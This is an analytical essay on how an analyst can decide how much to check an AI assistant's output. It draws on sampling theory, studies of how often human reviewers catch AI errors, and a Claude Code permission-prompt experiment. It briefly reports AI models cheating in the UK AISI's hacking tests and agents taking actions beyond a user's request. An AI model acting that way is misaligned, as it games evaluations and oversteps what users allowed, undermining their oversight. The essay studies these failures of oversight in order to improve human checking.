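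The rates also depend on the test. In AISI's hacking exercises, four models from OpenAI and Anthropic each tried to cheat in between 9.1% and 14.1% of their 475 runs, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. These were older models, and AISI used its own definition of cheating, so the figures aren't comparable with Gray Swan's. AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss some attempts. AISI also found no clear link between how capable a model was and how often it cheated, so a user can't infer a cheating rate from a model's general ability.

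A low cheating rate doesn't imply a low rate of other errors. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least in Gray Swan's tests, but Artificial Analysis found that it guessed 59% of the time when it didn't know the answer to a factual question. Published figures can help the analyst form a prior belief about a model, but she still has to check a sample of her briefs to learn how often it gets them wrong.

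## Which outputs should be checked, and when should the rate change?

If the analyst can't check every brief, she should start with the ones where a minute of checking saves the most. In the notation used so far, she can rank briefs by:

priority = q · c / V

A priority of 3 means that each minute of checking avoids three minutes of later loss on average. Suppose she has eight hours for 100 briefs of four kinds, her checks find every error, and repairs take no time:

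| Kind of brief | Number | Error rate | Loss from an escaped error (minutes) | Checking time (minutes) | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short summaries | 30 | 5% | 400 | 4 | 5 |
| Small companies | 20 | 12% | 600 | 24 | 3 |
| Court cases | 10 | 2% | 6,000 | 60 | 2 |
| Large companies | 40 | 2% | 600 | 24 | 0.5 |

She should check all the summaries, which takes two hours, and spend the other six on 15 of the small-company briefs. This avoids an average loss of 1,680 minutes. Starting with the highest error rate would avoid 1,440 minutes, starting with the highest stakes 960, and choosing at random about 830. With more time, she should also check the remaining small-company briefs and the court cases, but not the large companies, because checking those takes more time than it saves.

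US states face a similar choice with food benefits (SNAP). An experienced worker can recheck a case before the state pays, but states generally lack the staff to recheck every case. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates rechecking either the cases with the highest estimated risk of error or those in which an AI tool has flagged a specific possible error. A specific flag can also shorten the check by showing the reviewer where to look, but a reviewer who looks only there will miss any errors the tool missed.

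A good ranking lowers the error rate of the outputs that nobody checks. If b is the share of outputs she checks and h is the share of all errors that those outputs contain, *Auditing the Judge* (2026) gives the error rate among the rest as:

q · (1 − h) / (1 − b)

In the earlier example of 100 briefs with an average error rate of 4%, the 20 riskiest contained 60% of the errors. Checking those 20 leaves an error rate of 0.04 × 0.4 / 0.8, or 2%, among the other 80. Checking 20 at random would leave it at 4%.

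### Why some checks should be random

The analyst can't calculate h from the risky briefs alone, because she also needs to know how many errors the other briefs contain. If she never opened a large-company brief, the assistant could get much worse at them without her noticing. She should therefore also check a random portion of the low-priority briefs, even though none of those checks would be worth making on its own.

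*Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) shows how much a review of flagged cases alone can miss. The AI model Qwen labelled LinkedIn records for a statistical analysis, and people then read samples of the flagged and unflagged records. In a pilot of 350 records, about 91% of the bias in the results came from cases the model had failed to flag, although the 90% interval was wide, from 58% to 99%. The next round of checks therefore needed to focus on unflagged records. When the researchers added a location rule to the labelling, missed cases accounted for only about half the bias, so both flagged and unflagged records needed more checks.

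Statisticians call a sample stratified if it draws separately from each group. The analyst has to weight each group's results by the group's size. Suppose she has 1,000 briefs, checks all 200 risky ones and finds 24 errors, then checks 60 of the other 800 at random and finds one. Her raw error rate is 25 in 260, or 9.6%. But one error in 60 implies about 13 among the 800, so she estimates 37 errors in the whole pile, or 3.7%. This estimate is rough because much of it depends on a single error.

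The best way to divide her checks depends on her goal. To catch as many errors as possible in 100 checks, she should check only risky briefs. To estimate the overall error rate as precisely as possible, she should use Neyman allocation, which sets each group's sample in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results. If the error rates are 12% for risky briefs and 2% for the rest, she should check about 37 risky briefs and 63 others.

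*Governance by Evidence* (2025) used a stratified sample to correct an AI system's counts. A person reviewed 1,000 of 19,405 publications, and the researchers used the results to multiply one of the AI's main counts by 0.415. The reviewer did not see the AI's labels, because a reviewer who sees the AI's answer first may simply agree with it.

Targeted checks can improve the ranking too. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022) tested ways of selecting US tax returns for audit. A model that learned only from random audits selected returns worth $1.3 million to $6.2 million less than one that also learned from targeted audits. The analyst should therefore keep the results of both kinds of check and record whether each check was random or targeted.

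### Can the assistant's confidence guide the choice?

The simplest way to estimate q for each brief would be to ask the assistant how sure it is. This works only if the assistant is less confident when it is wrong, and the evidence on that is mixed.

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents consistently overstated their chance of success, but that their confidence still helped to rank their actions. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six models on one unusual task. For five of them, confidence ratings were either unrelated to whether the answers were right or tended to be higher when the answers were wrong. The ratings depended mostly on which model was answering.

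Comparing confidence across models is especially risky. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, Sánchez (2026) gave several models a quiz about charts. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro both stated an average confidence of about 98%, but GPT-5.6 Sol got 97% of the answers right and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 84%.

Other signs of risk, such as an exhausted search budget, may be more useful. Sánchez also gave six models questions about a folder of synthetic financial documents. When the folder held only the relevant documents, all six correctly answered every question that needed two linked look-ups. When it also held irrelevant ones, they got between 38% and 71% right on questions that needed five linked look-ups, although there were only seven such questions. In the cluttered folder, GPT-5.6 Sol was right 88% of the time when it answered freely and 44% when it had to answer because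 its search budget had run out. An analyst can see in an agent's log that it ran out of searches, without relying on its stated confidence.

She can test any such signal on briefs she has already checked. If the assistant erred in 8% of the briefs it called "90% certain", she should expect an 8% error rate in briefs with that label. If it erred just as often in the briefs it called "60% certain", she should ignore its stated confidence.

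### Dividing cases between people and AI

Even a reliable confidence rating doesn't determine which cases a person should check, because the person may not improve on the AI's answer. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) tested this with fact-checking in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They had GPT-4o estimate the chance that each of about 42,000 labelled statements from FEVEROUS was true. They then recalibrated the estimates against the known answers so that, for example, about 70% of the statements rated 70% were true.

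In the first stage, 1,501 adults in the US each judged 30 statements online. They saw the AI's estimate, could search the web, and earned 35 cents for each correct answer. Higher accuracy also raised their chance of winning another $20. They got 73.5% right, almost the same as the 73.3% they would have got by following the AI every time.

This average combines results that varied widely with the AI's stated confidence. When the AI put the chance of truth at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their own judgment added a lot. When it put the chance below 33% or above 69%, they did worse than if they had followed it. They also spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated 50%.

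In the second stage, a new group made 80,000 judgements under five policies. The AI-only row is a calculation for comparison, and the times count a statement that no person saw as zero:

| Policy | Correct | Human time per statement (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | 0 |
| People decide without AI | 68.9% | 48 |
| People decide, seeing the AI's estimate | 72.3% | 45 |
| People decide, seeing one of three AI ratings | 72.5% | 45 |
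| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest, seeing its estimate | 74.9% | 20 |
| AI decides confident cases; people decide the rest without its estimate | 74.7% | 16 |

Dividing the cases gave better results than having people review everything, in less than half the time. But compared with using the AI alone, the best policy avoided 1.6 errors per 100 statements and took about 33 minutes of human time, so it is worthwhile only if an error wastes more than about 21 minutes.

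The AI could still be wrong in some of the confident cases. If it rates a statement 70% likely to be true, following it is wrong 30% of the time. A person should skip checking that statement only if her own verdict would be wrong more often. The priority formula leaves out the checker's accuracy, so the analyst should lower the priority of any brief on which her check is unlikely to improve the result.

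Agarwal and colleagues attribute most of the problem to people's overconfidence in their own information. The reason may be different for experts. *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings* (Krass, 2025), an interview with Moehring, describes another experiment, in which more than 225 radiologists used an AI tool. The AI was more accurate than about three-quarters of them, but seeing its assessments didn't improve their accuracy on average, mainly because they gave those assessments too little weight. When the AI was uncertain, seeing its assessment made them less accurate. It may therefore be sensible to withhold the AI's estimate in uncertain cases. In the fact-checking experiment, doing so made almost no difference.

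The analyst shouldn't apply the 33% and 69% limits to her briefs. She doesn't have 42,000 known answers to recalibrate her assistant with, and some errors in her briefs are more serious than others. She can also settle many questions by comparing a figure with a filing, whereas the participants were amateurs who spent under a minute on each statement. The experiment is a reason to be wary of checks that only set one person's opinion against the AI's.

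### Dodge's plan for changing the rate

A user who gets used to an assistant may start to relax her checks by feel. In 1943 Harold Dodge, who worked for the Bell Telephone system, published a rule for doing this on a production line, which also says when to tighten the checks again:

1. Check every output until i in a row are clean.
2. Then check only a random fraction f of the outputs.
3. If one of these checks finds an error, return to step 1.

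The inspector corrects every error she finds. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) calls i the clearing number.

Suppose the analyst sets i to 50 and f to 0.1, and the assistant errs in 2% of briefs. On average, she has to check 87 briefs before she gets 50 clean ones in a row. She then checks one in ten until she finds an error, which takes another 500 briefs on average, 50 of which she checks. She therefore checks 137 of every 587 briefs, or about 23%. Hryniewicz (2011), in *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes*, gives Dodge's general formulas:

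average fraction checked: F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − q)ⁱ)

share of outputs left with an error = q · (1 − F)

The last three columns below show the average total time per brief if a check takes 24 minutes and finds every error, repairs take no time, and an undetected error wastes 600 minutes.

| Error rate | Briefs checked | Briefs left with an error | Minutes: Dodge's plan | Minutes: check all | Minutes: check none |
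|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 12.5% | 0.44% | 5.6 | 24 | 3 |
| 2% | 23.4% | 1.53% | 14.8 | 24 | 12 |
| 4.1% | 47.4% | 2.16% | 24.3 | 24 | 24.6 |
| 5% | 59.1% | 2.05% | 26.5 | 24 | 30 |
| 10% | 95.6% | 0.44% | 25.6 | 24 | 60 |

The share of briefs left with an error peaks at 2.16%, when the assistant errs about 4.1% of the time. The share is lower with a better assistant because there are fewer errors to miss, and lower with a worse one because the analyst is in full checking most of the time.

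If she knew the error rate, she would do better to check everything or nothing. But the plan doesn't require her to know it, and with these figures it takes at most only about four minutes longer per brief than the better of those two options, whatever the error rate is.

These are long-run averages, so they don't describe a new user's first briefs. Even with a flawless assistant, she would check about 55 of her first 100. Mayureesawan (2014), in *A Study of the Effect of Length of Production Line*, simulated the plan and found that the formulas were reliable across all tested settings only in runs of at least 2,000 items, which would take 20 weeks at 100 briefs a week. The simulations covered clearing numbers up to 30 and sampling fractions of a quarter or more, so the analyst's plan may need longer.

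The plan can also disrupt her work. At a 2% error rate, a single error found during sampling leads to an average of 87 full checks, or about 35 hours. Hryniewicz considers this sudden switch to full checking the plan's weakest point. In a gentler version by Dodge and Torrey, she returns to full checking only if she finds a second error within a set number of checks after the first, usually i. They also proposed a stricter variant, in which she also checks the next four briefs after the first error, in case the assistant has suddenly got worse. Other plans have several levels of checking. For example, she could move from checking one brief in ten to one in 100 after another long clean run, and go back up one level after an error.

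### If the error rate isn't stable

Dodge's formulas assume statistical control, meaning that every item has the same chance of error, independent of the others (Derman, Johns and Lieberman, 1959, *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*). Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that the plan still limits the remaining errors even when this assumption fails, but the limit is different.

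In the worst case, 15% of briefs go out wrong under the analyst's plan. This happens if the assistant does perfect work while she checks everything and gets every brief wrong once she starts sampling. She checks 50 clean briefs, then on average lets nine bad ones through before she catches the tenth, so nine of every 60 briefs go out wrong. Hryniewicz considers this case hardly realistic, since it takes an "evil demon" who always knows which phase the inspector is in.

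He finds a sudden jump in the error rate much more realistic. A formula he takes from a 1964 paper by Hillier shows that, with i = 50 and f = 0.1, a jump lets through on average at most about eight more errors than the 2.16% limit would allow.

Other plans keep their limit even when the error rate is unstable. Girshick's *Sampling Inspection Plans for Continuous Production* (1948) describes one that the US Bureau of the Census used for clerical work such as coding and punching cards. The analyst could adapt it by checking one random brief from every ten until she had found three errors. If this took at least 125 checks, she would start a new count. If it took only 30, she would check all 950 briefs in the next 95 groups of ten. In the long run, at most 0.9 × 3/125, or 2.16%, of her briefs would go out wrong, however the error rate changed. But Girshick warned that the quality could still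 be "highly variable and spotty", so one client might get most of the bad briefs.

### Adapting the plan to an AI assistant

An AI assistant can change overnight, so the analyst should return to full checking after an update without waiting for an error. If an update raises the error rate to 10% while she is checking one brief in ten, the assistant will produce about 100 briefs before she finds an error, and nine faulty ones will get past her, wasting 90 hours. Returning to full checking takes at least 20 hours, which is a lot if most updates do no harm. After a minor update, she could ask for 20 clean briefs instead of 50, although an assistant with a 10% error rate would pass that test 12% of the time.

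A new kind of task should also start at step 1, with its own count. Fifty clean briefs that each needed two look-ups are weak evidence about briefs that need five. If she kept one count for everything, a run of easy work could move her to light checking just before harder work arrived.

The plan also depends on her noticing errors. A missed error doesn't send her back to full checking, and during full checking it counts as a clean brief. If she detects a share s of errors, the formulas become:

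F = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s·q)ⁱ)

share of outputs left with an error = q · (1 − s·F)

At an error rate of 10%, the share of briefs left with an error rises from 0.44% to 3.0% if she catches 80% of errors, and to 7.0% if she catches half. The 2.16% limit no longer holds, because a worse assistant produces more errors that she misses even when she checks everything. If she never notices a certain kind of error, such as an omitted source, the plan will move her to light checking however common that error is.

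Finally, the limit applies to the average share of errors, so a wrong date counts the same as a mistake that loses the firm a client. While she checks one brief in ten, any particular error has at least a 90% chance of being missed. So she should keep the court cases out of the plan and check them all, and use the plan only for briefs in which an error would do limited harm. But if she can't tell beforehand which brief would be disastrous, she would have to check almost all of them to be confident of catching it.

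## How many errors do people catch when they review AI output?

Every calculation so far has assumed a detection rate, such as 80% or 99%. Researchers have measured actual detection rates by giving people material with known errors and counting how many they caught. The rates ranged from about 14% to almost 90%. Radiologists scored near both ends of that range, so the task seems to matter at least as much as the reviewer's expertise.

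### A dangerous command among routine ones

The lowest figure comes from a test of permission prompts in Claude Code. Before running a command on the user's computer, the agent can ask the user to approve or refuse it. For *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one routine prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the text had changed, so approving it did no harm.

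Just 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. An automated classifier, a model that approves or blocks commands in the user's place, blocked 937 of the same 1,053, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to work out the rest:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

The testers blocked 15% of the commands the classifier caught, but only 5% of those it missed. If people like them had reviewed every command in addition to the classifier, the share blocked would have risen only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

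Testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session blocked it about 17% of the time, compared with about 5% for those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so this compares different people, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the command's timing was randomized. Testers who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start.

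With more than 1,000 testers, chance alone could shift the 13.6% by only about two percentage points. It is much less clear how well the figure describes ordinary users. The testers worked in a test environment, where a bad command couldn't damage their own projects, so they had little reason to be careful. A developer with her own files at risk might block more. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful than usual.

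The experiment also covers only one kind of decision, a yes or no to a single command in the middle of other work. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, so they don't approve everything. Comparing a brief with a company's filings is a different task from either of these, so the analyst shouldn't assume that she catches only 13.6% of the errors in her briefs.

Anthropic sells the product that contains the classifier, and it published the result to explain why it was making the classifier the default. Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the experiment, which matters because a reviewer who blocked every command would have scored 100%.

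### A higher rate when bad actions are common

People did much better in an experiment that did not test a vendor's own product. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had people without software backgrounds supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants in the group that decided whether to approve each action let through 96 of 238 such overreaches, blocking about 60%. Automated review by a model blocked about 54%.

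The 60% rate in Yan's experiment is more than four times the rate in Anthropic's, but several differences between the experiments could each explain part of the gap. In Yan's, two in five actions were bad, there were only 18 to consider, and each prompt described the action in plain language. The bad actions also overstepped a request but weren't necessarily clearly dangerous.

### Teachers and an unfair mark

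A reviewer can notice that something is wrong and still leave it mostly as it is. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, studied this with 1,339 teachers in Greece. Each teacher saw a student's exercise with a mark of 5 out of 10, and a list showing which of the five answers were correct. The fair mark was 8 in one version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the other, where only one was. The researchers told a random half of the teachers that a colleague had given the mark, and the other half that an AI system had. The teachers then gave their own marks.

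A teacher who left the mark at 5 would be three points away from the fair mark. When the original mark was too harsh, teachers' own marks were on average 1.39 points from the fair one if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.59 if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for the teachers' characteristics, Goulas and colleagues estimated the difference at 0.30 points, a 22% larger gap for AI (95% confidence interval about 8% to 36%). When the original mark was too generous, the gap was about 1.9 points for a colleague and 1.8 for an AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

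*AI blind spot*, Monash Business School's account of the experiment, describes the result as a lower likelihood of correcting harsh marks. The paper's main measure is the average gap, which doesn't show how many teachers corrected the mark. An average of 1.39 could mean that 46% of teachers left the mark alone and the rest corrected it fully, or that every teacher moved it a little over halfway. Under the first reading, 53% would have left the AI's marks alone.

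The AI label therefore made a fairly small difference to how much teachers corrected. They left almost half of a three-point error in place even when they thought a colleague had made it, and they left more of it when it favoured the student. They may have cared less than usual, since no real student was affected and the only payment was a €0.50 donation to charity. But the answers were already marked, so finding the fair mark took little more than counting.

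### Doctors, programmers and lawyers

Trials in medicine usually measure whether doctors reach the right diagnosis after seeing wrong advice. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

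Physicians given unaltered advice ranked the correct diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those whose advice included planted errors. If the second group did as well as the first on the three unaltered cases, they were right in only about 62% of the altered ones. This figure only approximates a detection rate, because a physician who never opened the advice could also get the diagnosis right.

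*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did far worse when given wrong suggestions. Twenty-seven radiologists each read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%. When it was correct, all three groups were right about 80% of the time.

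But radiologists can also be very good at finding errors. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a study by Gertz and colleagues, who planted omissions, insertions, spelling mistakes and left-right mix-ups in 200 written reports. Senior radiologists caught 89.3% of the errors, and less senior ones caught 80.0%. Their task was to find errors, and they could recognise many of them from the text itself.

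Results from ordinary clinical documents are also fairly encouraging. According to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, human review cut the rate of clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. In *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation*, an audit of 50 AI drafts found one that described procedures nobody had performed. Five of the six physicians who used that draft removed the invented passage, and the one who didn't was the least experienced. With only six physicians, the true removal rate could be anywhere from 36% to almost 100%.

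In programming, people notice errors much more reliably when the errors make automated checks fail. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete Python tasks with a coding agent whose code was sometimes correct, sometimes had a defect that made the automated checks fail, and sometimes had a defect that those checks didn't catch. Participants readily noticed the defects that made the checks fail. They often missed the others while feeling highly confident, even though many of them had done some checking themselves. Some ran only generic checks that couldn't have exposed the defect, and others saw evidence of it but misread it.

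Lawyers' detection rate is harder to estimate, because nobody knows how many errors they remove before filing. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, found more than 1,000 court filings that contained fabricated citations. Fabricated citations are easier to catch than omitted precedents, which a lawyer can find only by redoing the research, as *From Process to Evidence* (2026) points out.

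| What the reviewers had to catch | How common it was | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Paid testers: a dangerous command | One per session | 13.6% blocked it |
| Radiologists: a wrong suggestion about a mammogram | 12 in 50 | 20% to 46% rated correctly, depending on experience |
| Teachers: a harsh mark from an "AI" | The only mark they reviewed | About half of the error removed |
| People without software backgrounds: an action beyond the request | 7 in 18 | 60% blocked |
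| Physicians: a wrong recommendation | 3 in 6 | About 62% diagnosed correctly |
| Emergency physicians: an invented passage | One in 50 drafts | 5 of 6 removed it |
| Radiologists: mistakes in written reports | Planted across 200 reports | 80% to 89% caught |

### Why reviewers miss errors

The best-known explanation for missed errors is that attention declines over time. Sharpe and Tyndall, in *The Sustained Attention Paradox*, trace the research back to Mackworth's wartime studies of radar operators, who detected fewer faint signals the longer they watched, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Within ten minutes, lifeguards get significantly worse at spotting a drowning swimmer, however experienced they are.

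Psychologists disagree about why people catch fewer errors as a session goes on. Some think attention is a limited resource that runs down with use, but that doesn't explain why a short break restores it so quickly. Others think repetition makes people respond automatically, but performance also declines in tasks too complex to do that way. Both explanations suggest that the analyst would catch more errors in several short sessions than in one long one.

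Still, declining attention explains only a small part of Anthropic's result. Among testers who saw the dangerous command early, after answering few prompts, 83% approved it. If all testers had stayed as alert as this group, the overall detection rate would have risen only from 13.6% to about 17%.

Another explanation is that people tend to miss what they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in 2005 that people searching images for a target miss it more often when few of the images contain one. People may show this *low-prevalence effect* because they stop searching sooner, or because they want stronger evidence before they report something so unlikely. Making people search longer would help with the first problem but not the second.

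Some of this effect is reasonable. If the analyst checked each brief for the time that minimises her total losses, she would catch 97% of errors when the assistant errs in 30% of briefs, 83% when it errs in 5%, and 15% when it errs in 1%. A low detection rate therefore does not prove carelessness when errors are rare and their consequences modest, but it is more worrying when a single error could wipe out a database.

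Anthropic's experiment can't separate tiredness from this change in expectations. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester has worked longer and has also seen dozens of harmless commands in a row. Interviews suggest that both matter. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues attributed their inattention to the assistant's record: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

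An experiment could separate the two by varying how often dangerous commands appear in sessions of the same length. Simply showing people fewer prompts may not help. Another group in Yan's study chose in advance whether to allow actions such as spending money or deleting files, forbid them, or be asked each time. This cut the average number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group blocked only 40% of the actions that went beyond the request, compared with 60% for people who decided on every action. In most cases where a bad action got through, a participant had approved it when asked.

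#### Anchoring and missing knowledge

Reviewers may also anchor on the answer in front of them, meaning that they start from it and adjust too little. The teacher experiment isolates this effect unusually well. Each teacher reviewed only one exercise, so their attention had no time to decline and no run of good marks could make them less careful. The list of right and wrong answers largely rules out lack of knowledge as a cause. That leaves mostly the influence of the existing mark, plus the additional influence of the AI label, although some teachers may have disagreed with the scoring rule.

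The trial in Pakistan shows that wrong advice causes wrong diagnoses, because it randomly assigned which physicians received that advice. But it can't show whether physicians knew enough to reject the advice and deferred to it anyway, or couldn't tell that it was wrong. Similarly, the radiologists' 80% success rate with correct suggestions in the mammogram experiment doesn't show how well they would have done alone, since following the suggestion would also have given them the right answer.

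None of these experiments tested whether polished writing makes anchoring worse. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls it plausible that people defer more to fluent, confident text, but notes that the studies it covers didn't test this directly. A fair test would give reviewers the same errors in a rough draft and a polished one.

Knowledge clearly matters in some cases. The most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions more than twice as often as the least experienced, and some programmers misread evidence of a defect that was already on their screens. But even the very experienced radiologists went wrong more than half the time. Among the Greek teachers, the AI label had its clearest effect on those who were younger, more highly educated or more confident with technology, although the differences between groups were too uncertain to support firm conclusions.

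Anthropic could have tested for missing knowledge by showing each tester the dangerous command again after the session and asking whether it was safe. Testers who had approved the command but now recognised the danger must have overlooked it the first time, or not cared. Training might help those who still thought the command was safe, but it wouldn't help the others much.

#### Telling reviewers where to look

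*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of a way to raise the detection rate. In the trial, 72 physicians diagnosed six cases with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, and three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three other AI models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

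The physicians might have improved because they paid closer attention to the doubtful cases, or they might just have deferred to the traffic light instead of to ChatGPT. The researchers would need to include cases in which the light was wrong to find out which happened.

Reviewers also can't rely on their own sense of how well they are doing. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), 12 people looked for errors made by agents that operate a computer. They found errors faster with a redesigned interface, but when they missed one, they were more confident that the agent had been right. The interface may have made a flawed record of the agent's work more convincing.

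### The arithmetic with measured rates

If the analyst caught only 13.6% of errors, she would need about 2,200 clean checks to rule out a 1% error rate, instead of 299. The table shows how her other figures would change. The third column applies to her 24-minute check, and the last assumes that she checks every brief and the assistant errs in 5% of them.

| Detection rate | Clean checks to rule out a 1% error rate | Break-even error rate | Briefs still wrong after checking all |
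|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 299 | 4.1% | 0% |
| 80% | 373 | 5.1% | 1.0% |
| 60% | 498 | 6.8% | 2.0% |
| 17% | 1,761 | 24% | 4.2% |
| 13.6% | 2,202 | 30% | 4.3% |
| 5% | 5,990 | 81% | 4.8% |

Differences between good reviewers have little effect on the number of checks needed. An analyst who catches 80% of errors needs only a quarter more clean checks than one who catches them all. Small changes matter far more at the low catch rates near the bottom of the table. The decline that Anthropic measured over a session, from 17% to 5%, more than triples the number of checks needed.

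Catching few errors also makes a long check hard to justify. At a detection rate of 13.6%, the 24-minute check is worth doing only if at least three in ten briefs are faulty. If the analyst finds that her rate is this low, more of the same checks won't help much. She needs a different kind of check, such as tracing each figure to its source, or she may be better off writing the brief herself.

Clean results are also much weaker evidence when the reviewer misses most errors. For the assistant whose error rate is equally likely to be 1% or 10%, 20 clean checks by a perfect reviewer lower the chance of the 10% rate from 50% to 13%. If the reviewer catches only 13.6% of errors, 20 clean checks lower it only to 44%.

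Dodge's plan fails for the same reason. If an assistant errs in 10% of briefs and the detection rate is 13.6%, about 9.8% of briefs would still contain errors, yet her records would show a long run of successful checks.

An analyst who records only the errors she finds will also underestimate the error rate. If she catches 13.6% of errors and finds an error in one of every 100 briefs she checks, the assistant is making errors in about 7.4% of them. To estimate the true rate, she would have to measure her detection rate first, then divide the rate of errors she finds by it.

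A colleague can measure a reviewer's detection rate by planting errors in the briefs she checks, but the result will probably be too high if there are many of them. If half the briefs contain a planted error, she will expect errors and look harder for them than in a normal week, when one brief in 50 is faulty. Planting errors at that natural rate avoids the problem, but testing her on 20 errors then takes 1,000 briefs. Even then, if she caught 16 of the 20, her true detection rate could be anywhere from 56% to 94%, and she would need between 317 and 531 checks that find no errors to rule out a 1% error rate.

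## Do people check less than they should?

A reviewer who misses most errors may still be checking the right amount if errors are rare enough. To show that she checks too little, someone has to work out how much checking is best for her and find that she does less. Most evidence about AI users doesn't include that comparison. Since at least 2000, psychologists and engineers have disagreed about whether it is needed, in a dispute over people who monitor automated aircraft systems.

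### The dispute over complacency

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published the best-known evidence of complacency. In their flight simulation, people steered and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine gauges and corrected faults. The system occasionally failed to correct a fault, and the person was supposed to notice and step in. People caught about a third of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, but about four-fifths when it kept switching between high and low. When watching the gauges was their only task, they caught nearly all of them. The researchers concluded that consistent automation had made people complacent.

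Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that missed failures don't prove complacency. Every glance at the gauges takes attention away from steering. Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds, and the pilot's best plan, given her other tasks, is to look at that gauge every 30 seconds. She will miss two faults in three even if she follows the plan exactly. They count a person as complacent only if she looks less often than the best plan requires.

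Parasuraman's best reply is to compare his groups. Everyone had the same tasks and the same screen, and people whose automation varied in reliability caught more failures, so people with constant automation presumably could have too. But the comparison doesn't show how much looking more often would have hurt their steering and fuel management. People also have a good reason to look more often when their automation's reliability keeps changing.

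In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tried to measure checking directly. Their participants ran a simulated life-support system with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers counted how many of the readings needed to verify each diagnosis each participant looked up. Participants who had seen the aid make mistakes in training looked up more. This count is better evidence of how much people check than missed failures are, but it compares them with a standard of complete verification, which isn't always worth the time.

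The pattern could also arise without anyone weighing whether checking is worthwhile. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduced it with a simulated network of simple units that learns from experience. The network showed the basic complacency effect, the effect of changing reliability, and the effect of periodically returning control to the operator. If people learn in the same way, habit may lead an operator to stop checking, whether or not that is the best plan.

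### How often should a supervisor look?

Moray and Inagaki's argument requires a model of the best plan. John Senders had developed one for instrument dials, and *An Investigation of the Visual Sampling Behaviour of Human Observers* (Senders, Elkind and colleagues, 1966) tested and extended it for NASA. The model starts from a theorem in signal processing that reconstructing a wave from separate readings takes at least two readings per cycle. If the fastest movements of a dial's pointer repeat W times a second, an observer should check the dial at least 2W times a second. A pointer with a W of 0.48 needs about one look a second, and one with a W of 0.03 needs a look only every 17 seconds.

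*Visual Sampling Processes Revisited* (Eisma, Cabrall and de Winter, 2018) summarises how well people matched this rule. Five students watched four dials for an hour a day over 30 days, and the number of looks per second at each dial was close to 0.05 + 2.44W. With six dials and different participants, it was 0.18 + 0.61W. By the second formula, people looked at the slowest dial more than three times as often as they needed to, and at the fastest only half as often as they needed to.

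Even that shortfall depends on what people learned from each look. An observer who can read a pointer's speed as well as its position needs only W looks a second. By that standard, people looked at the fastest dial almost exactly as often as they needed to.

Eisma and colleagues repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 students and got similar results. Using modern eye-tracking, they also found that participants decided where to look partly from the position and speed of the pointers, so they weren't following a fixed schedule. An analyst doesn't need to follow one either, and she should check an agent again sooner if she has just seen it do something odd.

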